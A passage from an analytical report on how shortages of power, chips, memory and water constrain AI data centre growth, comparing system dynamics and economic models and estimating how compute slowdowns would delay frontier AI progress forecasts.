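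Owners who can't convert their halls cheaply have more reason to keep old chips running. They can also install newer chips in less dense racks, though these racks may be less suitable for the largest models. Microsoft's longer estimate of its buildings' useful life implies that it expects to reuse them, but a longer estimate also reduces its yearly depreciation.

### Shortages of memory and wafers

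Replacing chips also requires a supply of new ones. An AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough to exchange data quickly. A shortage of any one of these limits how many finished chips can be made. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that TSMC's most advanced processor production was tight, as were high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary memory and storage chips that servers need.

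SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were four and five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. According to TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, the research firm Omdia estimated that memory costs had risen about fivefold since early 2025 and storage costs threefold. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre operators delayed or abandoned purchases. Such delays worsen the shortage of computing, which raises rents and keeps old chips in service.

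While chips are scarcer than power, the best place for a new chip is usually a site with spare electricity, where it adds computing capacity without replacing an older chip. Accordingly, AI companies in early 2026 renewed their contracts for older H100 and H200 clusters while also renting new ones, so few old chips came back onto the market. If memory becomes plentiful after 2027 and power doesn't, the incentive will reverse, and developers will start replacing chips that still work.

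### Chips waiting for power

Some companies already have chips that they can't switch on. In a podcast interview reported by Tom's Hardware in November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that he was facing this problem at the time. By October 2026, the time Microsoft took to put new equipment to work after delivery had fallen by about 20% in one quarter in its largest regions. But it spent $45.2 billion that quarter instead of the expected $50.7 billion, because partners were late in supplying data centre capacity.

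Amazon has had a similar problem. Business Insider, citing internal emails, reported on 21 October 2026 that the company's cloud division, AWS, had expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August, before the sites for them were ready, and roughly $3 billion more each month. Some of the racks went to warehouses because certain data centres lacked power, according to *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026). At least one team had no clear plan for moving its racks into a data centre, according to *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026).

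Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware close to its destination is good practice. IBTimes UK adds that the emails don't show that all the racks were idle, and that a buyer who waits until the building is ready may miss the delivery slot. Jassy had written in the spring that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. That is consistent with the emails, since the racks in the warehouses hadn't been installed.

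The IEA estimates that a complete AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so $3 billion of racks would need at least 60 to 75 MW. AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025, or 325 MW a month, so the early deliveries amount to about a fifth of the capacity AWS adds, or somewhat more because racks are only part of a data centre's cost. A wait of a few weeks would matter little, but the emails as reported don't show how long the racks stay in storage.

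Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry might be in storage or without power. By the same method, those chips would need at least 4 to 7.5 GW, or a quarter to almost half of what AI data centres added in 2026. The Amazon emails support only a small part of his estimate. It would also be odd for so many chips to sit unused while old ones rent at rising prices, although chips without power can't be rented out.

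A chip loses value in storage even though it doesn't wear out. With efficiency improving 40% a year, a chip stored for 12 months starts out with 29% less computing per watt than the newest chip. It has missed the year in which it would have earned the most. If its owner lacks power and another company has some to spare, the world also loses the computing that company could have done with the chip.

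According to people who spoke to Business Insider, some AWS sites have room for more racks but no electricity for them. Amazon could in principle switch off older servers at those sites and use their power for new ones. It may not have done so because customers still pay for the old servers, or because the halls can't cool a 142 kW rack.

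## Models of the feedback loops between AI, energy, water and hardware

Shortages of electricity, cooling and chips affect each other, often years later. For example, a shortage of computing keeps old chips in service. Where power is scarce, these chips use electricity that more efficient ones could use, which prolongs the shortage. Forecasts that extend each trend separately miss these effects.

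System dynamics is a method for simulating feedback loops. A model contains stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, such as working data centres, and flows, such as construction and retirement, which change the stocks. Equations make the flows depend on the stocks, and a computer calculates the results at each time step.

### How a construction delay causes overshoot

Suppose a region has 100 GW of working data centres when demand for computing jumps to the equivalent of 140 GW. These numbers are purely illustrative. The model has two stocks, working data centres and data centres under construction, and three rules:

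- A chip rents for $2 an hour when capacity equals demand. Each gigawatt of shortage adds 5 cents, and each gigawatt of surplus takes 5 cents off.
- Every year, developers order 10 GW for each dollar by which the rent exceeds $2.
- A data centre opens three years after its developer orders it.

| Year | Working capacity | Rent per hour | New orders | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 GW | $4.00 | 20 GW | 20 GW |
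| 1 | 100 GW | $4.00 | 20 GW | 40 GW |
| 2 | 100 GW | $4.00 | 20 GW | 60 GW |
| 3 | 120 GW | $3.00 | 10 GW | 50 GW |
| 4 | 140 GW | $2.00 | 0 | 30 GW |
| 5 | 160 GW | $1.00 | 0 | 10 GW |
| 6 | 170 GW | $0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The rent stays at $4 for three years because no new data centres have opened, so developers keep ordering. By year 2 they have 60 GW under construction to fill a gap of 40 GW. Capacity ends up 30 GW above demand, even though developers stop ordering as soon as the shortage is over. If data centres opened after one year instead of three, capacity would rise to 120, 130 and then 135 GW, and approach 140 GW without passing it.

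The delay causes overshoot only because developers ignore capacity already under construction. If they subtracted it from the shortage before ordering, they would order 20, 10 and then 5 GW, and capacity would never exceed 140 GW. This is hard in practice because developers do not know their competitors' orders, and the public queues include many projects that will never be built.

Growing demand can hide an overshoot. If demand grew 10% a year from 140 GW, it would absorb the surplus in two years. At 60% a year, the recent growth rate of AI data centres, it would do so in five months. Overbuilding therefore does the most harm when growth slows.

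Chip retirement also removes a surplus, and can then cause a new shortage. If a fifth of the chips retired each year and nobody replaced them, 170 GW would shrink to 136 GW in the first year, and the rent would rise above $2 again.

### Better chips and limited grids

Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, apply this method to the whole data centre industry. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that advises energy businesses. Their model runs from 1980 to 2060 and separates AI data centres from general-purpose ones. For each type it tracks the number of data centres, their computing capacity and their power capacity.

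Much of the model concerns chips, which improve as manufacturers make transistors smaller. If S is the transistor size, then for each piece of silicon:

computing speed = β × (reference size ÷ S)^n

power = P₀ × (S₀ ÷ S)^α

Here β, P₀ and S₀ set the starting point, and n is usually between 1.7 and 2. Efficiency is speed divided by power, so smaller transistors improve it only if n is larger than α. With n at 2, halving the transistor size makes the chip four times as fast. If α were 1, the chip would use twice as much power, so its efficiency would double.

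Chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience:

price = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^−λ

Q is the total number of chips produced so far, C₀ is the price of a chip when that number was Q₀, and λ sets how quickly the price falls. Cheaper chips lower the price of computing, which attracts more customers and leads developers to build more data centres. The developers then buy more chips, which lowers chip prices again. This is one of five reinforcing loops in the model. In another, growing demand for electricity leads to investment in the grid, which after a delay allows the grid to supply more data centres.

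Four balancing loops slow or steady this growth. In one, developers order fewer data centres once capacity catches up with demand, as in the small example above. In another, operators choose more efficient chips when electricity makes up a larger share of the price of computing.

Power and chips limit construction through one rule:

share of desired data centres built = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power needed) and (available chips ÷ chips needed)

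If developers want to build 20 GW, the grid can supply 15 GW and there are enough chips for 12 GW, they build 12 GW. More grid capacity wouldn't help until chip production increased. This model describes the recent mix of unused chips and unused sites fairly well, but it counts only grid power, and developers can get around that limit by installing their own generators.

In the base run, data centre energy use more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing by about 4% a year. AI data centres in North America overtake general-purpose ones in power capacity in the 2040s according to the paper's results, but in the 2030s according to its abstract. Both dates look late, because the IEA-based outlook has AI accounting for about half of data centre electricity worldwide in 2030.

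Özgün and colleagues also test what happens when the grid grows more slowly. In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 GW a year, which is always enough. When they cut the available power to a half or a quarter, AI data centres start to fall behind in the 2030s, and their energy use falls in proportion. They are inconsistent about general-purpose data centres, writing first that competition for power also affects them and then that they are unaffected.

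In the base run, 15 GW a year is enough, which may be the most important result. SemiAnalysis projected that American data centres would add 21 GW of demand in 2026 alone. If demand in the model grew that fast, the grid would limit construction years earlier than it does in these scenarios.

### Four scenarios for the United States

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, uses system dynamics to compare possible futures up to 2030. Paccou and Wijnhoven (2024) introduced the approach in *Artificial Intelligence and electricity*. *The triangle that explains AI's energy problem*, from Schneider Electric, gives figures for the United States from a model that combines data on data centres, grid capacity, chip production and AI adoption.

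| Scenario | AI electricity use in 2030 | Average power | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable AI | 261 TWh | 30 GW | Efficient hardware and deliberate restraint |
| Limits to Growth | 127 TWh | 14 GW | Slow grid connections, permits and too few workers |
| Abundance Without Boundaries | 504 TWh | 58 GW | Rapid building despite an unstable grid |
| Energy Crisis | 186 TWh, down from 254 TWh in 2028 | 21 GW | Growth, then shortages and political backlash |

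Electricity use in the highest scenario is four times that in the lowest. The Limits to Growth scenario has less AI computing because developers can't build as quickly as they want, while in Sustainable AI the industry, utilities and regulators choose slower growth.

Energy Crisis is the overshoot scenario, in which AI's electricity use falls by 27% in two years. Owners would have to shut down data centres or run them much less. In the small example, a surplus only lowered rents, but this scenario has harsher causes, namely regional power shortages and emergency regulation. Nothing so far in 2026 resembles such a fall. The Texas pauses affect new projects, and the country has tens of gigawatts under construction. A decline by 2028 would probably require a collapse in demand or a government order that covered data centres already in operation.

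These scenarios are not forecasts, and Schneider Electric attaches no probabilities to them. Even the highest may be too low, because Ostrovsky's extrapolation to 100 GW of American AI capacity in 2030 would mean average use of 60 to 80 GW. Schneider Electric has also used system dynamics to study the Texas grid under three paths for AI demand.

### Learning and the spread of AI

En-ROADS is a climate simulator that the non-profit organisation Climate Interactive developed with the MIT Sloan School of Management. Users move sliders to change its assumptions and see the effects up to 2100. Data centres became a separate sector in July 2026, according to Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026). Their electricity use comes from a multiplication:

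electricity = population × GDP per person × computing per dollar of GDP × energy per unit of computing

Climate Interactive describes three reinforcing loops:

- As people use more AI, developers find new applications for it, and its use spreads to more industries.
- As the industry gains experience, computing gets cheaper, so people use more of it.
- AI makes the economy more productive, and a larger economy uses more computing.

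In the two balancing loops, the cost of building and running data centres and the cost of the energy they use hold back growth. Experience reduces both costs, so the loops weaken over time.

The progress ratio sets the speed of this learning. In Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*, a ratio of 0.8 means that new data centres need 20% less energy per unit of computing each time capacity doubles. A tenfold increase in capacity is 3.3 doublings, so energy per unit would fall by 52%.

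In the baseline, electricity use by data centres of all kinds grows just under 3% a year, from about 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. The 2026 figure is high, since the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and, even at AI's current pace, their use would not grow that much in a year.

The loop through economic growth is switched off in the baseline because estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. If AI made the world economy 25% larger by 2100, scaling electricity use with the economy would by itself raise data centres' use from 6,500 to about 8,100 TWh. The first loop is also unusual among these models because it lets AI become more useful as people use it. However, its strength depends on total use of computing rather than on how much computing developers use for training.

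En-ROADS has no regional grids, construction queues or on-site power plants. Data centres in the model can always buy all the electricity they need. The model can therefore help answer questions about AI and the climate, but it can't show whether a site in Virginia will have to wait seven years for a grid connection.

### The rebound effect

More efficient chips use less electricity per calculation, but they also make calculations cheaper, so people run more of them. The extra use cancels part of the saving, which is called the direct rebound effect. If demand responds strongly enough to the lower price, total electricity use can rise.

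The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity, which measures how much use changes when the price changes. With an elasticity of −0.7, a 1% fall in price increases use by about 0.7%. Suppose new chips halve the electricity needed for each calculation. Then:

electricity use afterwards ÷ before = 0.5 × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

How much new chips lower the cost of computing depends on which costs they cut. Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre, so halving the electricity bill alone lowers the cost of computing by only 3.5%. If the new chips also halve all the other costs per calculation, the cost of computing falls by 50%.

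| Price elasticity | Electricity use if only the power bill halves | Electricity use if all costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 50% of the old level | 57% |
| −0.7 | 51% | 81% |
| −1.2 | 52% | 115% |

New generations of AI chips usually offer more computing per watt and per dollar, so the right-hand column is closer to what happens in practice. Whether total electricity use then rises or falls depends mostly on an elasticity that nobody has measured well for AI.

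The same effect occurs in reverse when Özgün and colleagues halve the performance of new chips in the DNV model: total energy use falls drastically. Each calculation needs more energy, but computing becomes so expensive that customers buy much less of it. Doubling the performance raises energy use only slightly.

Past efficiency gains slowed the growth of data centres' electricity use. Özgün and colleagues cite estimates that this use doubled worldwide between 2000 and 2005, grew by 56% in the next five years, and then rose only marginally. Operators ran more work on each server, improved their cooling and moved computing into large, efficient data centres. AI has since grown faster than these improvements can offset, as the 60% rise in AI data centre power in 2026 shows.

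A frontier developer whose site can't get more power will normally use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same electricity. The rebound is then complete, so the efficiency gain speeds up AI development but doesn't reduce demand on the grid.

An indirect rebound occurs when AI makes the whole economy grow and the growth uses more energy. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that without climate policies, both kinds of rebound can erode or reverse the emissions savings that AI makes possible. They also stress that AI's emissions rise now, while new clean technologies may take years to spread.

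Sterman's simulations with En-ROADS suggest that AI would cause more warming indirectly, through economic growth, than through data centres' own emissions. Those emissions add about a tenth of a degree by 2100, according to Walsh in *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*. If AI raises world output by 25%, warming increases by a further 0.3 degrees, from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Making AI more energy-efficient hardly changes the result. The model's user has to assume the productivity gain, so the simulations show the effect of strong growth but don't estimate its likelihood.

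### Income, prices and efficiency

Economists can also add AI to models of energy markets. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, do this for the United States with the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM). GCAM finds the prices at which supply and demand match, so AI competes with factories and other users for electricity. The equation for AI is:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

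E is electricity use in year t, S is the amount of computing in FLOP, and γ is the energy used per FLOP, including cooling and other overhead. The model calculates S from income and prices, while Kim and colleagues choose how γ changes over time.

With γ fixed, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity that year. The 2030 figure lies between Schneider Electric's two higher scenarios.

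The results depend heavily on the income elasticity, which measures how much faster AI use grows than the economy. If the economy grew 2% a year for 20 years, it would become 49% larger. Demand for AI computing would grow to 1.9 times its original level with an elasticity of 1.6, 2.7 times with the baseline value of 2.5, and 4 times with 3.5. In the simulations, the highest value raises mid-century electricity use by 146% and the lowest reduces it by 56%, according to the review version of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026).

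Changing the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 changes electricity use by at most 5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that higher prices would do little to limit demand. That is probably right for electricity prices, but the test is weaker evidence about the price of computing. Chips don't improve in the baseline, so computing probably never gets much cheaper, and even very price-sensitive customers have little to react to.

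*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez et al., 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, uses a model of the whole economy and finds that American electricity prices could rise by 8.6% if renewable energy and transmission lines expand too slowly. If electricity makes up 7% of the cost of computing, that rise would make computing 0.6% more expensive. At a price elasticity of −0.7, demand would then fall by 0.4%. A model in which scarce power affects AI only through its price will therefore show almost no limit, and it will leave out the real one, which is the years-long wait for a grid connection or a turbine.

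Kim and colleagues also model efficiency gains. In their rapid case, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or grows by about 34% a year. AI's electricity use then falls so low that they call the result implausible and use the case only as a stress test. Yet 34% is within the 26% to 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for real chips, so the more likely problem is that demand for computing grows too slowly in the model. They do test income elasticities of up to 10, and find that with rapid efficiency gains, electricity use grows strongly only at very high elasticities.

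The model's computing figures are also unreliable as absolute amounts. Its baseline value of γ is equivalent to 13 billion operations per joule. An H100 is rated for about 1.4 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about a hundred times as many, even when its share of server and network power is counted. Low utilisation and cooling can't explain the gap. At the baseline γ, all American AI in 2030 would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, less than a single 1 GW site full of GB200s could perform at 40% utilisation. Kim and colleagues adjusted γ to match observed electricity use, so the error need not affect the electricity projections, but the FLOP figures are unsuitable for estimating how large future training runs could be.

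### Limits on a planetary scale

*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) applies the ideas of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a system dynamics model called World3 to study population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the 2025 paper's diagrams of causes and effects, a reinforcing loop drives the growth of AI until the industry runs into barriers such as a shortage of data, poor returns on investment, scarce electricity or organised opposition. If growth also damages the resources it depends on, the industry can overshoot and then collapse.

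The diagrams are useful for finding connections, and they include local opposition, which most of the numerical models leave out. But they can't show which barrier comes first or how much it slows growth. Two loops can look equally important in a diagram even if one is a hundred times stronger.

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, add AI to the 2004 version of World3. They assume a share of industrial output goes to AI and convert this spending into pollution from carbon emissions and electronic waste. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so AI doesn't raise productivity or use up metals.

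When Guliyeva and colleagues add AI to the World3 model, pollution peaks 4% higher than in the standard run and is 45% higher in 2100. The percentage for 2100 is so large partly because pollution in the standard run has fallen by then. They present the work as a proof of concept and warn that their inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. They show that AI can be included in World3, but their results are little evidence of how fast AI will grow.

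*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when steady growth would reach physical limits. The time to reach a limit is t = k ÷ r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k depends on how far current levels are from the limit. For example, k is about 10 if the limit is the point at which waste heat from energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Reaching it would take about 1,000 years at 1% growth and 67 years at 15%.

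The 67-year figure comes from applying AI's growth rate to all the energy humanity uses today, about 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used only about 415 TWh, or 1.5 exajoules, in 2024. If only their use grew by 15% a year, it would reach the same limit about 40 years later. More importantly, Nachtrieb and Smith treat the growth rate as an input. They note that high energy prices and better efficiency could slow growth, but neither affects demand in their model. The calculation shows that 15% growth can't last for centuries, but not when in the next decade it might slow.

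### What each model includes

The table compares how the models treat four factors that affect the pace of frontier AI. "Inside" means the model calculates the factor and uses it to calculate the growth of AI or data centres. "Outside" means the modeller sets the factor in advance.

| Model | Electricity | Water | Chip retirement | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özgün and colleagues (DNV) | Inside, with grid limits | Absent | Inside, in little detail | Absent |
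| Schneider Electric | Inside, with grid limits | Not described | Not described | Outside, as growth in model complexity |
| En-ROADS | Inside, without local limits | Absent | Not described | Partly inside, as new uses for AI |
| Kim and colleagues (GCAM) | Inside, without local limits | Absent for cooling | Absent | Absent |
| *Limits to AI Growth* | In words and diagrams | In words and diagrams | Not described | In words and diagrams |
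| Guliyeva and colleagues (World3) | Outside, as a carbon footprint | Absent | Outside, as electronic waste | Absent |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Supply inside, AI demand outside | Absent | Absent | Absent |

None of these simulations joins all four. Another model may, but the wider research suggests it would be unusual. In *Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 12,825 studies of water or energy in mining, chip-making, data centres and electronic waste. Of 856 studies on data centres and water, only 21 calculated the water used to generate electricity. Fewer than 1% of the studies on data centres and energy looked at both how data centres affect their surroundings and how their surroundings affect them.

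The studies that model both water and electricity leave out other parts. Xiao and colleagues' 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability* calculates both for American AI servers, while Akinade and colleagues describe a water loop only conceptually. Water is probably the least serious omission from a national model. New sites can use dry cooling, so a modeller could approximate the water limit by reducing those sites' computing by 5% to 15% in the hottest hours. Leaving out water matters more in a model of one town, or of older sites that can't change their cooling.

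A model without grid limits can't show delays, because it assumes every data centre gets power as soon as its owner is willing to pay. This makes it a poor guide to 2028, though it can still give reasonable results for 2050, by which time utilities could have built the missing lines.

Leaving chip retirement out of a model matters most when power stops growing. The model would then show constant computing capacity, although replacing old chips with better ones could keep raising it by 26% to 40% a year. If chip shipments stopped growing instead, the model would overstate capacity, because it would add every new chip to the total without subtracting retired ones.

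AI capability is the most serious omission. Customers and investors spend more on computing when AI becomes more useful, and a model that leaves this out needs another driver of demand growth, which in GCAM is income. But AI data centre power grew by about 60% in 2026 and chips improve by up to 40% a year, so AI computing may be growing 2.2x a year. In an economy growing by 2% a year, this would require an income elasticity of about 40, four times the highest value that Kim and colleagues tested.

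A model that leaves out AI capability can't show how a power shortage affects AI progress, or whether better AI would help engineers design chips and power plants faster. Forecasts of AI progress such as GATE start from capability, but usually treat electricity, water and ageing chips much more simply.

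## From limits on computing power to the pace of AI progress

If shortages of power and chips cut the yearly growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold, the pace of frontier AI progress would probably fall, but by less than half. Better algorithms also improve models, and a developer can give its largest training run a bigger share of the chips it already has. How much these measures help depends on whether research needs more and more chips, which nobody has settled.

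### Better algorithms

An improved algorithm reaches the same capability with less computing. Forecasters therefore use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5x to 3x a year for pretraining, the first and longest stage, and from 3.5x to 10x a year for all stages together.

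If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. If growth in training compute then slows to 2x a year, effective compute grows 6x, and progress that used to take 12 months takes about 17. If algorithms weren't improving at all, the same slowdown would stretch 12 months of progress to 24.

This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when chips are scarce. They may not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

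### A bigger share for the largest run

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows only 1.5x a year, and one developer owns 20% of it and uses an eighth of its own chips for its largest training run. That run takes 2.5% of the world total, about what Epoch AI estimates for a frontier run today. For the developer's training compute to grow 3x a year, the run's share of the world total has to double every year.

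The share going to a single run can't keep doubling for long. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the American company with the most AI data centre power might have 33% of the country's total and use up to 80% of that for one run. If the same percentages applied worldwide, one run could use at most 26% of the world's AI data centre power.

| Year | World total | Largest run | Run's share | Growth of the run |
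|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5% | |
| 1 | 150 | 7.5 | 5% | 3x |
| 2 | 225 | 22.5 | 10% | 3x |
| 3 | 338 | 67.5 | 20% | 3x |
| 4 | 506 | 134 | 26% | 2x |
| 5 | 759 | 200 | 26% | 1.5x |

The run reaches the ceiling during the fourth year and then grows only as fast as the world's total computing power. By the end of that year, the run is 53 times its original size, while the world total has grown fivefold. A slowdown in total computing power could therefore take three or four years to affect the largest training runs.

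Most of this room for growth comes from giving the run more of the developer's own chips. Raising the developer's share of the world's chips from 20% to 33% would make the run 1.65 times as large, and at most three developers could have a 33% share at once. Raising the run's share of the developer's chips from an eighth to 80% would make it 6.4 times as large, but those chips are already used to serve customers and run experiments. A developer could probably cut back on both for a 100-day run, but hardly for a whole year. If it never gave the run more than half its chips and its share of the world's chips stayed at 20%, the run could use at most 10% of the world's chips, and the fast growth would end after two years.

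Slower growth may also shrink the share of chips that developers want to use for training. In its chip forecast, Epoch AI reasoned that a developer should spend similar amounts of computing on training a model and on serving it. If each model takes four times as much computing as the last, a developer training the new one while serving the old one would use 80% of its chips for training. By the same reasoning, if each model takes only 1.5 times as much, training would get 60%. OpenAI's even split between research and inference in 2025 already put research well below 80%.

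### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the best-known attempt to work out the largest training run that physical limits allow. It estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

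| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data estimate starts from about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, over 30 times the largest known training set of the time. Images, video and sound might triple the supply. Latency is a limit because a model processes its data in a sequence of operations, each of which must wait for the previous one. Adding chips to process larger batches helps only up to a point.

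A training run needs all four, so the lowest ceiling decides. Epoch AI expected that to be power, followed by chips.

It worked out the power needed from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that drew 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the speed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

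27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 = about 6 GW

To estimate the power supply, it assumed that the capacity of all American data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A developer with 26% of that could use about 8 GW, slightly more than the training run needed.

The supply assumptions now look much too low. AI data centres worldwide had roughly 46 GW in late 2026. If half of that is in the United States, the share EPRI assumed for 2025, the country already has about 23 GW, more than three quarters of what Epoch AI expected in 2030. BloombergNEF now projects at least 118 GW, rather than 90 GW, for all American data centres in 2030. Epoch AI had said that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity, but it left this out of the estimate to be cautious. Developers have since ordered their own generators, with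 a total capacity of tens of gigawatts.

Other assumptions were a bit optimistic. Epoch AI assumed that each H100 would need 1,700 watts, including cooling, but its later figures imply about 2,030. It also expected delivery of electrical transformers to take up to two years, and some now take three to four. Its projected power range for a single campus has held up so far, since Colossus 2 has passed 1 GW and Microsoft's Fairwater site should pass 2 GW in 2028.

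Training compute is also on course to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so growth of 3x a year would be enough. Which limit developers will reach first is less certain. While memory for AI chips is scarce, the supply of chips may hold developers back before power does.

### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's estimate covers how large a training run could be, but not what the resulting model could do. *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, simulates the effects of AI on the economy. In the simulation, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. This raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research. GATE calculates investment in computing instead of assuming a fixed path, and it includes adjustment costs that make very rapid expansion more expensive. A modeller could represent slow grid connections by raising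 these costs, but only roughly.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that *GATE*, with its median settings, predicts that AI able to do almost everything will arrive in 2034. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The group's own model predicts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading developer, and then how fast AI could improve itself.

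The group's forecasts are sensitive to the assumed supply of chips. With median settings, its older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. Roughly two of the five years' difference come from inputs to research, mostly computing power. About one of those years comes from slower growth in the leading developer's computing power and staff, and the other from including researchers' need for chips to run experiments. About two more years come from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because it allows for diminishing returns to research.

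The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the following update, the group began to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly, which lets it test policies that reduce the available computing power. The group hadn't updated its projections of computing power and staff since December 2025, and one of its forecasters thought those projections were now too low. The forecast dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for government restrictions.

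The same update links computing power to capability through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score:

ECI = a + b × log(effective compute)

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds the same number of points. The best models scored 161, and the top score was rising by 15 points a year.

A simpler version of the forecast shows how a slowdown would affect the timeline. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated when the speedup reaches 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the gain depends only on effective compute, and training compute grows 2x a year instead of 4x while algorithms still improve 3x a year, it takes about 29 months. That is a delay of eight months,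 and it would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed too.

### Slower computing and longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict much longer delays because they assume that algorithmic progress does slow down. They forecast time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a given success rate. The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

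They make two assumptions. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves according to:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computing used for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ ÷ β times the rate of E. Slower growth in computing therefore hits a model twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If a developer always divides its research computing in the same way, the forecast needs only one line:

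future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate. If its research computing grew only 1.5x a year, time horizons would double about every 21 months instead of every seven.

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing at its historical rate, and that growth after 2030 continues at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in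 the years of slower growth.

OpenAI's path reflects the company's planned spending, not a shortage of electricity, but the formula applies whatever slows the growth of computing power.

It also allows a rough test of moving chips from experiments to training. Suppose a developer doubles its final run from 10% to 20% of its research computing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon grows with effective compute to the power of 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. In the long run the horizon changes by a factor of:

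(2 × (80 ÷ 90)^0.95)^0.454 = 1.30

The horizon lengthens by 30%, but only once, which is worth less than three months of progress at the old rate. Even this gain is doubtful, given that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments in 2024. The company presumably thinks experiments are worth more than the formula implies, so they are a poor source of spare chips.

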